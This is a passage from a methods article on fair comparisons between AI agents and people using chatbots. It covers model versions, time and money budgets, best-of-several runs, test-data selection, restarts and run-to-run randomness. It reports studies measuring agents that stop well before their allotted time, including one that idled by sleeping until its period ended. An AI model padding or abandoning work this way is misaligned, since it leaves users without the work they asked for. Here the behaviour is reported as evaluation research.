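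The second bracket is what people would have gained from the new model, which the report credits entirely to autonomy. The opposite mismatch, an old agent against people with the new chatbot, would put the agent 18 points behind. The choice of versions can therefore move the result by 28 points, while the two comparisons with matched versions differ by only 4.

The new model raised the agent's score by 16 points and people's by 12, so the gap between them shrank by 4 points. A researcher with all four scores can report this and also that the agent is still behind. The mismatched comparison also hides the change in the gap. If a buyer has a use for the mismatched figure, the report has to name both model versions and make no claim about what autonomy adds.

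### METR's fixed-task pilot

How much the mistake matters depends on *C*(new) − *C*(old), the gain people get from a newer model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published on 30 November, measures this gain directly, though in hours instead of points. All the participants had to reduce the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active human time, which excludes waiting for the machine.

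People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Random assignment matters here because stronger programmers might otherwise choose the newer model, and their skill would then look like an effect of the model. The pilot also fixed the task and gave everyone AI, so participants couldn't skew the results by choosing their tasks. In METR's second developer trial, which compared work with and without AI, participants submitted their own tasks, and 30% to 50% of them told METR they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI.

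The older model in the pilot, Opus 4.6, came out after Opus 4.5, which was released in late November 2025. The newer one, Fable 5, was released in June 2026, so the two were at most about seven months apart. A human study can easily take that long from its first session to publication.

Suppose researchers compared a Fable 5 agent with people who used Opus 4.6 on this task for eight hours. If the pilot's estimate is right, those people would do about as well as people with Fable 5 who stopped after 4.4 hours. Few readers would accept a study that took 3.6 of the eight hours away from one side, but giving that side an outdated model has the same effect and is much easier to overlook.

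The speed-up doesn't reveal how many points the older model costs. Since people with Opus 4.6 at eight hours are level with people with Fable 5 at 4.4 hours, the gap at eight hours is whatever the Fable 5 group gains in the remaining time:

*C*(new, 8 h) − *C*(old, 8 h) = *C*(new, 8 h) − *C*(new, 4.4 h).

If participants have found nearly every improvement by 4.4 hours, the gap may be a point or two, which would not overturn a clear win for the agent. If they are still making steady progress, the gap could be large enough to reverse the result. Researchers can tell which case applies by saving intermediate versions of each participant's work.

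The estimate compares two groups of people, so it can't show whether an agent running either model would have beaten them. METR describes the sessions as hybrid runs of a human and an AI, so people who only paste code into a chat window might gain more or less from a newer model. The 1.8 figure also comes from a pilot with a single task. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its research posts.

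A different task could easily give a different number. METR (2026) separates the tasks that people did before they had AI from those they do once they have it. It argues that uplift should be lowest on the old tasks and highest on the new ones, with the gain in the value of people's work somewhere between. People shift their time towards work that AI makes easier, which they can't do when the task is fixed. The same reasoning probably applies when people move from one model to a better one. Correcting an old human score by 1.8 would be a mistake, but the pilot shows that a researcher can't assume the correction is small.

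### Keeping the versions together

The best protection is to fix the snapshot before the first session. Researchers can request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of an alias, check when the provider plans to retire it, and use it in both arms through the developer interface. They should also run the agent while the software it depends on still works. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, which developers had used to build agents, on 26 August 2026. An agent that depended on it would have needed rebuilding even if the model had stayed available. Researchers can avoid retirement altogether by downloading and keeping an open-weight model, but testing one answers the buyer's question only if the buyer would consider using it.

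When people have to use the real chat product, researchers outside the company can't freeze it. They can instead interleave the two arms by doing some agent runs in every week that people take part. For example, OpenAI changed the model behind "chat-latest" on 28 May and 24 June 2026, so people using the model behind that alias from 10 May to 10 July would have used three snapshots. An agent using the same alias only in the last week would have used only the newest. If the agent runs were spread over the whole period, both arms would use all three snapshots in similar proportions, and researchers could compare the arms within each stretch between updates. This doesn't help if the agent uses a different model from the one in the chat product.

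If the human sessions are already over, the researchers can rerun the agent on the old snapshot. In the invented example, this takes a day of computing and gives a fair result of 44 against 50. The result describes a model that people may have stopped using, but it prevents the false 10-point lead. The scaffold should stay the same in the old and new runs, or its improvements will be credited to the model. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the Center for AI Safety's tests of agents on freelance projects, where both changed. The best new result came from Fable 5, which completed about 16% of projects at a quality that a paying client would accept, compared with 4.17% for the previous leader, Opus 4.6. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolding, according to the version on Human Progress, so the increase reflects changes in both the models and the scaffolding.

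Learning how people do with the new model requires testing them with it, but a small bridging sample can be enough to catch a serious error. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that testing people with AI on 50 one-hour tasks would cost around $10,000 for each new model, or perhaps ten times that with experts. At the lower rate of $200 an hour, testing 15 people for eight hours each would cost $24,000.

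Suppose these 15 people average 62 with the new model, with a standard deviation of 15 points between individuals. The standard error of their average is 15/√15, or about 3.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8 points either way. If the agent's score of 60 is exact, its lead over people with the new model is between −10 and 6 points. That rules out the reported lead of 10 points but doesn't show which side is ahead. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take more than 200 people.

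People who join later may also differ from the original participants, if only because everyone has had more practice with chatbots. The bridging sample should therefore include some people who are randomly assigned to use the old snapshot, as in METR's pilot. If they average 55 and the original group averaged 50, then 5 of the 12 points that seemed to come from the new model may come from differences between the participants.

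## What is an equal time budget for a person and a machine?

Once both sides have the same model, researchers have to decide how much work each may do with it. Giving each side eight hours does not guarantee an equal budget, because a person spends some of those hours waiting for programs to finish, and an agent can run in several copies at once. METR's fixed-task pilot counted only active human time, a rule with no obvious counterpart for a machine.

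### Six units for one day's work

Clock time is the total time from start to finish. Active human time leaves out the waiting. Agent-hours add up the clock time of all copies of an agent, so four copies running for eight hours use 32 agent-hours. Tokens measure how much text the model reads and writes. Hardware use counts the hours each side occupies a computer or a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Money combines wages and the cost of model use.

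Suppose a programmer with a chatbot spends 8 clock hours on the slow program, 5 of them active. At $100 per active hour plus $40 of model use, the total is $540. Four copies of the agent run for 8 hours at $60 per copy, for a total of $240. For the other units, assume that tokens cost $10 per million, that each copy's $60 is spent entirely on tokens, and that the programmer and each copy have their own computer, which the employer already owns.

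| Unit | Person with chatbot | Agent, four copies | Eight-hour copies that would match the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 8 hours | 8 hours | Any number |
| Active human time | 5 hours | 0 hours | No number |
| Agent-hours (the person counts as one worker) | 8 | 32 | 1 |
| Tokens | 4 million | 24 million | Two-thirds of one |
| Hardware | 8 computer-hours | 32 computer-hours | 1 |
| Money | $540 | $240 | 9 |

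The agent and the person have already had equal clock time, but the agent has had six times as many tokens and less than half as much money. A researcher could therefore call anything from two-thirds of a copy of the agent to nine copies an equal budget, and clock time sets no upper limit on the number of copies. The agent uses no active human time until somebody writes its instructions and checks its work. If that takes an hour at the same wage, the agent's bill rises to $340.

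The winner can depend on the unit used to measure the budget. Say the programmer cuts the running time by 60%, while a single copy of the agent cuts it by 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points across copies. If the employer runs several copies and keeps the best result, the average saving is about 58% with four copies and about 62% with nine. The agent then loses by 10 points if the two sides have equal agent-hours, which allows one copy, and wins by about 2 if they have equal money, which buys nine.

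A sensible unit for the budget is whichever resource is scarce. Someone with a deadline tomorrow cares about clock time, and a laboratory whose GPUs are all busy cares about hardware. Most buyers care about money, within some deadline. The simplest matched comparison gives one person and one copy of the agent the same clock time and the same kind of computer. Researchers can also record usage in the other units so that readers can convert.

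An equal money budget depends on billing details that have nothing to do with ability, even though money looks like the fairest common unit. If the employer also pays for the programmer's three hours of waiting, the person costs $840, and the same money buys 14 copies of the agent. Discounts matter too. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) paid roughly 60% less than the list price for Claude Sonnet 5 because of caching, which makes text cheaper if the model has recently processed it. With that discount on both sides of the invented case and no pay for waiting, the person costs $516 and each copy $24, so equal money buys 21 copies instead of nine.

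Caching can also fail. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a cost of $746.55 for one agent whose cache never engaged, and estimate that it would have cost $168.20 with working caching. Readers can't detect such failures when a study reports only the final bill, but they can work out the cost themselves from token counts and list prices.

### Budget curves

A budget curve plots each arm's score against the time, tokens or money it has had. A study with one cut-off measures only one point on each curve. If the curves cross, which arm scores higher depends on where the cut-off is set.

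In *RE-Bench* (2024), a set of seven research engineering tasks in machine learning, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR found that agents outscored human experts when time was short but fell behind when both had longer. They compared agents with 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both sides had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

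The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh, helps explain the shapes of the two curves. People needed time to learn a task and accomplished little in the first two hours, but then kept improving their work. Agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops.

The tasks had to allow both patterns to appear. They included making GPU code run faster, repairing a corrupted model and training a language model to answer questions. Parikh explains that METR wanted some progress to be possible early on, because scores that are all zero aren't informative, and wanted the maximum score to be out of reach even after eight hours. If anyone could finish a task perfectly in three hours, the scores would not have shown the experts' later progress, and the curves might never have crossed.

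METR held time equal mainly because it was simple. According to Parikh, a comparison in dollars should vary spending on labour and computing separately, since an hour of a person's work cost much more at the time than an hour of an agent's tokens. Varying them separately is hard when every data point takes an expert a working day.

All the expert attempts lasted eight hours, so the two-hour scores presumably come from people who were pacing themselves for a longer job. Someone with only two hours might read less, try an obvious improvement and submit it. The early part of the human curve may therefore understate what experts can do in a short time, and the agents' fourfold lead may partly reflect this. Running separate attempts for each time budget, with the limit announced beforehand, would fix the problem, but this costs much more with people than with agents.

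At the other end, the 32-hour total combines attempts by several experts who each had a day, and the human score is the best of those attempts. One expert who worked for four days might have done better or worse.

The agents in RE-Bench ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so their scores are out of date. By August 2026, agents had beaten human experts at several automatically scored research tasks, including training small language models (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Agents did less well at open-ended research. When Kirgis and colleagues gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers, the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected what the agents wrote.

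On tasks like those in RE-Bench, the point where people overtake agents has probably moved to much longer time budgets, if it still exists. People with chatbots also have better models than in 2024, so their scores at a given budget have presumably risen too. A new study therefore can't rely on the old crossing point.

### Several short attempts or one long one

An agent that gets stuck in a loop can start again with an empty memory, so a natural way to use a long time budget is to split it into several attempts and keep the best. In RE-Bench, agents ranked between roughly the 10th and 40th percentile of the human experts over eight hours. The Cognitive Revolution reports that taking the best of several independent attempts raised their ranking considerably, though not to the level of the top experts.

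For a task with a pass mark, the arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.2 of success, four independent attempts give a 59% chance of at least one success. The formula is too optimistic when the agent fails the same tasks every time. In *CentaurEval*, for example, ten independent attempts would have let Copilot alone solve about 6.5% of the tasks, roughly twice the share it actually solved.

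A person can't split a time budget into independent attempts the way an agent can. A programmer who starts again after two hours remembers the failed approach, which may help or hinder the new attempt. To get four independent attempts, a researcher has to hire four people. Comparing the best of four agent runs with the average person therefore gives the agent an advantage that the person didn't have. This can still be the right comparison for a buyer, because running extra copies of an agent costs much less than hiring extra programmers, but the report should describe it as best of four against one.

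Somebody or something also has to pick the best attempt. This is easy for the slow program, because the agent can time each version and submit the fastest correct one. If the researchers instead score all four entries and report the highest score, they use information the agent didn't have when it submitted.

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the effect of this mistake on their own program, Orcetra. Orcetra tries many statistical models on a dataset and keeps the one that predicts best, but it isn't a language model agent. Zhang and Zhao compared it with two established programs that do the same job, on 104 datasets. Orcetra won on 37.5% of the datasets when its model was selected using the final test data, and on 32.7% when it was selected using separate data. Both results came from the same searches, so using the test data added 4.8 percentage points.

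The advantage tends to grow with the number of attempts. If *K* candidates are equally good and each measured score contains independent random error with standard deviation *τ*, the highest score exceeds the true level by approximately

*τ*√(2 ln *K*).

An agent with a bigger budget can make more attempts, so a researcher who reports the highest test score may see scores rise with budget even if the agent isn't getting any better. Zhang and Zhao found that the formula overstated the error in their case about fivefold, partly because all the candidates were scored on the same test data and shared much of the error. They recommend using the formula as a warning sign and looking more closely at any lead smaller than its result.

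### When the limit decides the score

A budget binds if the side that has it would do better with more. *AutoDataBench* shows how strongly a budget can bind. Each agent received an existing task and a record of another model's attempts at it, and had to write a new task that would be useful for training that model. The new task had to be neither too easy nor too hard, meaning that the model solved it one to four times in six attempts. It also had to test the same kinds of decision as the original and be more than a copy with the names changed.

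With 45 minutes per task, none of the five agents scored above 0.20 out of 1. Luo, Wang and colleagues then gave the highest scorer, Kimi K3, 180 minutes, and its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. Most of the earlier failures had involved the difficulty of the agents' new tasks. To find out how hard its task is, an agent has to run another model on it, adjust the task and run the model again. When a single trial takes up a large part of the 45 minutes, the agent has no time to repeat it.

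The longer runs also used maximum reasoning effort, while the shorter ones used the default, so it is uncertain how much of the increase came from the extra time. Luo, Wang and colleagues therefore claim only that the score went up, and don't treat the near-tripling as the effect of time alone. The score rose in all three groups of tasks, from 0.06 to 0.44 in one of them. Comparing Kimi K3 with a human team at 45 minutes would have shown the effect of the time limit more than the agent's ability.

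The short and long time limits are almost equal when compared by money instead of minutes. About 19% of the short runs and 60% of the long ones produced a usable task, but the long runs cost more, so each usable task cost $11.88 with the short limit and $12.62 with the long one. A buyer who needs a thousand training tasks and has no deadline could use either limit.

By the same figures, four short runs would cost $8.92, against $7.62 for one long run. If every short run had the same 19% chance of success, at least one of the four would be usable 56% of the time, nearly as often as the long run. The true figure is probably lower, because some original tasks are harder to work from than others. Still, part of the benefit of a longer limit might come from having more chances, and a study would need a best-of-four condition to test this.

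A time limit also covers different activities for agents and people. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distance of galaxies from images. Running code and other tools took between 54% and 73% of the time, depending on the language model, and generating text took the rest. Wiedmann and colleagues limited time instead of tokens because a token limit would have restricted how much the agent wrote but not how long its code ran.

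Equal clock time is fair only if the computers are equal too. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 27% of its time generating text and 73% running tools. If the provider made the model twice as fast, an agent with this split could do about 16% more work in the same time. A computer that ran the tools twice as fast would let it do about 57% more. A study that gives the agent a powerful server while people use their own laptops therefore lets the agent do more work within the same time limit.

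The split also shows the problem with counting active time for people and clock time for the agent. Eight active hours might take a programmer two days of clock time, because time spent waiting for code to run doesn't count. If the agent's waiting didn't count either, Claude Sonnet 5 would use only about 2.2 active hours in an eight-hour run. Active time is a good measure of what a person's work costs, but it doesn't work as a shared limit for people and agents.

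More time does not always raise the score either. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model finished more often with 20 minutes than with 5, but the average score of its finished runs fell. The largest model improved on both measures. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time helps an agent with a good approach, while a weaker agent may continue with a bad one until it has something to submit.

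Part of the fall occurred because weak runs that would have run out of time under the 5-minute limit finished under the 20-minute limit and pulled the average down. When Wiedmann and colleagues looked only at settings with at least three finished runs under every limit, the fall disappeared. Overall, 19.3% of runs hit the limit before submitting an answer. A budget curve that leaves out such runs can slope the wrong way, so it should either include them as zeros or show the share of runs that finished alongside the score.

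### Budgets that agents leave unused

Agents often stop long before they have to. In the research experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, and could check its remaining time and money at any moment. The two main runs, which used Claude Opus 4.8, each spent less than half of the money. One agent stopped with seven hours left, although its AI reviewer had just rejected its paper again.

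A further run, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, stopped after just over two days because it had used up the $3,000, with nearly 100 hours left. It had spent most of the money testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The Opus agents had the same time and money allowances, but neither limited them.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents work for as long as a user asks. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and added an instruction to work for a full period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, with a different period each time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times.

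When asked to work for the longest time requested on each task, Fable stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about 30% of the requested time. At that rate, it would use about two and a half hours of an eight-hour allowance. The requested time had much more effect on how long Fable worked on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve, so it would probably use more of its allowance on the slow program than on a question with one right answer.

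An agent that runs for its full time budget may not be working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question. In 11 of them Astra was still working near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then issued a command to sleep until the time was up. Rechecking can be useful, but a study that logs only running time would count all 49 as using the full budget.

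Leaving time unused doesn't always lower an agent's score. When the requested working time went from the shortest to the longest, the score stayed the same on nearly two-thirds of tasks and rose on only about a quarter. But the gain can be large, as on one computer-use task where an agent scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

A budget curve for an agent needs two versions, one that plots the score against the time allowed and one that plots it against the time used. If one agent scores 50% after using two of its eight hours and another scores 50% after using all eight, they sit at the same point on the first plot but at different points on the second. The second plot can make extra time look harmful, because agents may stop early on easy tasks and keep working on hard ones. People also stop early, so researchers should record their times in the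 same way.

### Limits that nobody enforces

A comparison can also be unfair because one side exceeds its time limit. In their original comparison, Zhang and Zhao gave Orcetra and its two competitors 60 seconds for each of 513 datasets. Orcetra won on 57.1% of them, but it used a median of 120 seconds, while the competitors used 62 and 70. Orcetra checked the elapsed time before trying another model but never interrupted one that was already running, so a slow calculation that started at 59 seconds continued until it finished.

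Zhang and Zhao had also run four datasets at once on a single computer. With less computing power available for each dataset, the competitors tried fewer models, whereas Orcetra kept trying models and took longer. Zhang and Zhao later repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. A separate process now enforced the deadline, each program had an equal share of the processor, and Orcetra could no longer use the test data to choose its model. Its share of wins on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining lead over either competitor could easily have been due to chance. Choosing the model with the test data accounts for only about 5 of the 25 percentage points, so Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the fall to unequal computing resources.

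An agent can overrun in the same way if its scaffold checks the time only between commands, because one command may start a calculation that lasts an hour. Running several copies on one computer also causes the crowding problem, and on the slow program it would disturb the timings that the agent relies on. Zhang and Zhao's advice to stop each run from outside and report its actual time alongside its allowed time applies here too. The equivalent for people is to close access to the work at the deadline, so that nobody can keep improving an entry afterwards.

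### Is a restart elicitation or human help?

If an agent stops with most of its time left, a researcher can accept the result or tell it to continue. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives agents ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do well on a benchmark. According to a leaderboard note that Kirgis and colleagues quote, a person prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the ten hours were over.

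One can defend this prompt as elicitation, which means getting an agent to show its full ability, because it contained no ideas about how to train a model and the benchmark is supposed to show what an agent can do in ten hours. But an autonomous agent, by definition, gets no human help after the first instruction, and deciding whether the work is good enough to hand in is part of the job. Even a bare "continue" signals that the agent should not have stopped. The extra runs in *CentaurEval* showed that help without advice can still raise scores.

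If a program that sees only the clock could have sent the same message as the person, researchers can build it into the scaffold, apply it to every run and call the result autonomous. The person in the PostTrainBench runs did nothing that such a program couldn't do, so the scores are reasonable evidence of what GPT-5.5 can achieve with a better scaffold, but not of what it does when left alone. A ranking is fair only if the other agents that stopped early got the same treatment.

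Kirgis and colleagues automated the restart in their run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, the scaffold had another model review the paper, then sent the agent back to work with the review. A review gives the agent much more guidance than a prompt to "continue", but no person was involved, so the run was still autonomous. The run's cost includes the reviews.

The researchers' main runs are harder to judge. The agents submitted papers that their own reviewers rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time, and the researchers then extended the deadline by 24 hours. The researchers also found the text unreadable and asked for a clearer rewrite. They disclosed both decisions, and the extension suited their aim of finding the upper limit of what the agents could do. Since the agents failed even with this help, it strengthens the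 negative result. If the agents had succeeded, comparing them with people who had kept to the original deadline would have been unfair, and the request for a rewrite would have counted as human feedback.

The answer also depends on the purpose of the study. A buyer can write a script in a few minutes that restarts the agent when it stops, so a comparison of the best available options should include one if it improves the work. A study of whether the person still adds anything to the agent should have the person do the restarts and count the time this takes, including time spent watching the agent. *AgentTime* did not restart its agents when they stopped, because stopping was the behavior it measured.

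If researchers rerun the agent only when its score disappoints them, they are running a best-of-several comparison and selecting the best run themselves. They can fairly replace a run that crashed because of a power failure if they decide beforehand what counts as a crash and also let a person whose computer failed start again.

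## What takes the place of a random seed when one side is a person?

Researchers usually run a program several times with different seeds to find out how much its result depends on luck. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so the same program should give the same result when run again with the same seed. A person can't repeat a task under the same conditions, because they remember their first attempt. Researchers often can't repeat a hosted model's run exactly, even with the same seed.

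### Randomness that both sides can share

Some of the randomness in a study belongs to the task, and there both arms can use the same seeds. If the task is to train a small language model, seeds determine the model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and a lucky seed can make a mediocre training recipe look good. Suppose researchers test the agent's recipe and the person's recipe on the same seeds. The variance of the difference between the two scores is

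Var(*A* − *C*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*C*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *C*).

If a seed that helps one recipe tends to help the other, the covariance is positive and the comparison becomes more precise without extra runs.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, used shared seeds to compare agents. The agents had to reduce the number of steps that a small GPT model needs to reach a set level of error. To claim a record, an agent had to pass a test that a human contestant could also take. It had to train the model with its recipe on eight seeds that it couldn't change, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand times.

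Training isn't fully repeatable even with a fixed seed. In 42 of roughly 100 runs, Prime Intellect's agents discovered that the same recipe and seed gave slightly different results, because the GPUs are not deterministic. These differences were much smaller than those between seeds, so a shared seed still helped the agents detect small improvements. This may not be true of other training tasks. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such low-level effects alone caused about as much variation as changing the seed. Researchers can check this before the study by training one recipe several times on a single seed.

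### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one. A seed can fix the draws, and a temperature of 0 removes them by making the model always take the most probable token. Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the sampling, and that whether the arithmetic is repeatable depends on how the server processes requests.

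In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the main cause of nondeterminism to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The order can change the result because computers round numbers. Starting with 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities at different times of day, which can change the token the model picks when two are almost tied.

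To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, such software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

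Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can use this kind of software, which serving frameworks have begun to adopt. They also need to keep the hardware constant, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of GPUs can change the answers too. Researchers who use a company's hosted model can't control the software or the hardware. In November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described batch effects as large enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore them.

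In an agent's run, one different token can lead to a different command, whose output becomes part of the next prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B had to make the same small change to Django, a widely used web framework. Both runs used temperature 0 and were identical for the first 93 tokens. The first agent then searched one file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

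Temperature 0 can also lower an agent's score. With the same scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. Researchers may choose 0 to make runs repeatable, but these runs would still have varied. It makes more sense to use the settings that suit the model and repeat the runs.

### How far apart identical runs end up

An agent's average over many tasks is fairly stable. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, in 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. Within a combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation *σ* was typically 1.5 points. The number of repetitions each agent needs for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* is roughly

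*n* ≈ 16*σ*²/*δ*².

With *σ* = 1.5, this gives 9 repetitions for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point.

Results on individual tasks are much less stable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model did them twice at temperature 0. *AgentLens* (2026) evaluated one agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score still had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, because good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancelled out. Comparisons with people usually include few tasks, so less of the luck cancels out.

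Prime Intellect's experiment shows how much runs of the same model can differ on one long task. It made 153 autonomous runs with 18 models. Each run used eight high-end GPUs, and some lasted more than a week. The starting recipe needed 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. After 24 hours of agent time, two runs of the same model with the same scaffold were about 54 steps apart. The difference was 43 steps after 100 experiments and 40 after 300,000 output tokens.

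After 24 hours, the leading runs of the two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, had reached 3,010 and 3,045 steps. That 35-step difference is smaller than the usual distance between two runs of one model. If that distance averages 54 steps and the results follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 48 steps. By the formula, detecting a true difference of 35 steps would then take about 30 runs of each model. Larger differences can be detected with far fewer runs. Fable 5 was 230 steps ahead of Kimi K2.7 at the same point, which is hard to attribute to luck.

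Prime Intellect couldn't afford 30 runs per model. It started at least three for most models, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. Under the same assumptions, the best of three runs would be about 40 steps ahead of the average run at that point, so the published figures show what a model can reach with several tries. The human record is also a selected result, the best from a public contest. Fable 5's final result of 2,726 steps closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and that record. Because both results were selected, the 82% figure is little evidence of how a typical run compares with a typical person.

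Even with far more repetition, rankings can be unreliable on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked three coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each agent with two models, 52 times per combination. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the range of the six averages. In simulated comparisons with three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

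Researchers often call repeated agent runs "seeds", which can be misleading. In this experiment, the seed number was a label that none of the code read. The runs differed because of the model's random choices and whatever changed on the company's servers. Researchers who report "three seeds" should explain whether they fixed any random choices or just ran the agent three times.

### A sample of people instead of seeds

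On the human side, researchers test a sample of people instead of repeating runs. One person's result reflects that person's skill as well as luck, so a study needs enough people to average out both. Each person should do each task only once, but researchers can collect more data by giving each person several different tasks.

The order of the tasks matters because people learn the tools as they go and tire towards the end. If everyone started with the airfoil program, it would look harder than it is because people would still be getting used to the chatbot. Researchers can avoid this by balancing the order across participants.

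In a hypothetical study, 24 people each do 4 of 20 tasks. The researchers can include all 20 tasks in each position in the order (first, second, third and fourth), with four of them appearing twice. If they repeat a different four tasks in each position, five people will do each of 16 tasks, and four people will do each of the remaining four. The researchers can then assign people to the resulting task schedules at random. An agent that starts every run with an empty memory doesn't need this balancing.

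Each person tries a task only once, so the study can't show whether someone who failed was unlucky or lacked the skill for that task. Random variation in the chatbot's responses adds to the luck. By contrast, an agent that fails a task in all five runs probably can't do it, while three successes out of five suggest that luck matters.

### Tasks, people and runs in one model

In statistics, a mixed model combines a fixed quantity, here the average gap between the two arms, with random deviations for the tasks and people sampled. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes its use in defence tests with real operators, where a simple version accounts for good and bad days so that testers can generalise beyond the few days they observed.

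For the invented study, let scores run from 0 to 1. The score of agent run *r* on task *j* is

*A*ⱼᵣ = *μ* + *δ* + *t*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ + *u*ⱼᵣ,

and the score of person *i* with a chatbot on the same task is

*C*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *t*ⱼ + *p*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

The average score of people with the chatbot is *μ*, and *δ* is the average gap the study is meant to estimate. The term *t*ⱼ is the general difficulty of task *j*, which affects both arms equally and largely cancels out if both do the same tasks about equally often. The gap can vary by task, and *d*ⱼ is how far the gap on task *j* is from the average. The person's ability is *p*ᵢ, and *u*ⱼᵣ is the luck of one agent run. Everything else on the human side goes into *e*ᵢⱼ, including the person's luck, the chatbot's randomness and how well the task suits that person.

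The study has 96 human sessions, and the agent does each task five times, for 100 runs. Each source of variation matters less as the study samples more of it:

| Source of variation | Variance | Number sampled | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap across tasks | 0.06 | 20 tasks | 0.0030 |
| Differences between people | 0.02 | 24 people | 0.0008 |
| Remaining human variation | 0.18 | 96 sessions | 0.0019 |
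| Agent runs | 0.10 | 100 runs | 0.0010 |

The variance of the estimated gap is the sum of the contributions:

0.06/20 + 0.02/24 + 0.18/96 + 0.10/100 ≈ 0.0067.

The square root of the gap's variance is its standard error, 8.2 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 16 points. If the agent leads by 10 points in this study, the true gap could be anywhere from 6 points in favour of people to 26 points in favour of the agent.

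Agent runs are the easiest part of the study to increase, but they contribute little of the remaining uncertainty. Other changes to the design do more:

| Design | Human sessions | Agent runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 96 | 100 | 16.1 points |
| 50 agent runs per task | 96 | 1,000 | 14.9 points |
| 40 tasks, 2 agent runs per task | 96 | 80 | 14.5 points |
| 48 people | 192 | 100 | 14.3 points |
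| 40 tasks and 48 people, 5 agent runs per task | 192 | 200 | 11.4 points |

With the same number of human sessions, 80 agent runs on 40 tasks give a slightly smaller margin than 1,000 runs on 20 tasks. Even an unlimited number of agent runs on the original tasks would leave a margin of 14.8 points. The first few runs help, because a single run per task would give a margin of about 20 points. After that, the money is better spent on more tasks and more people.

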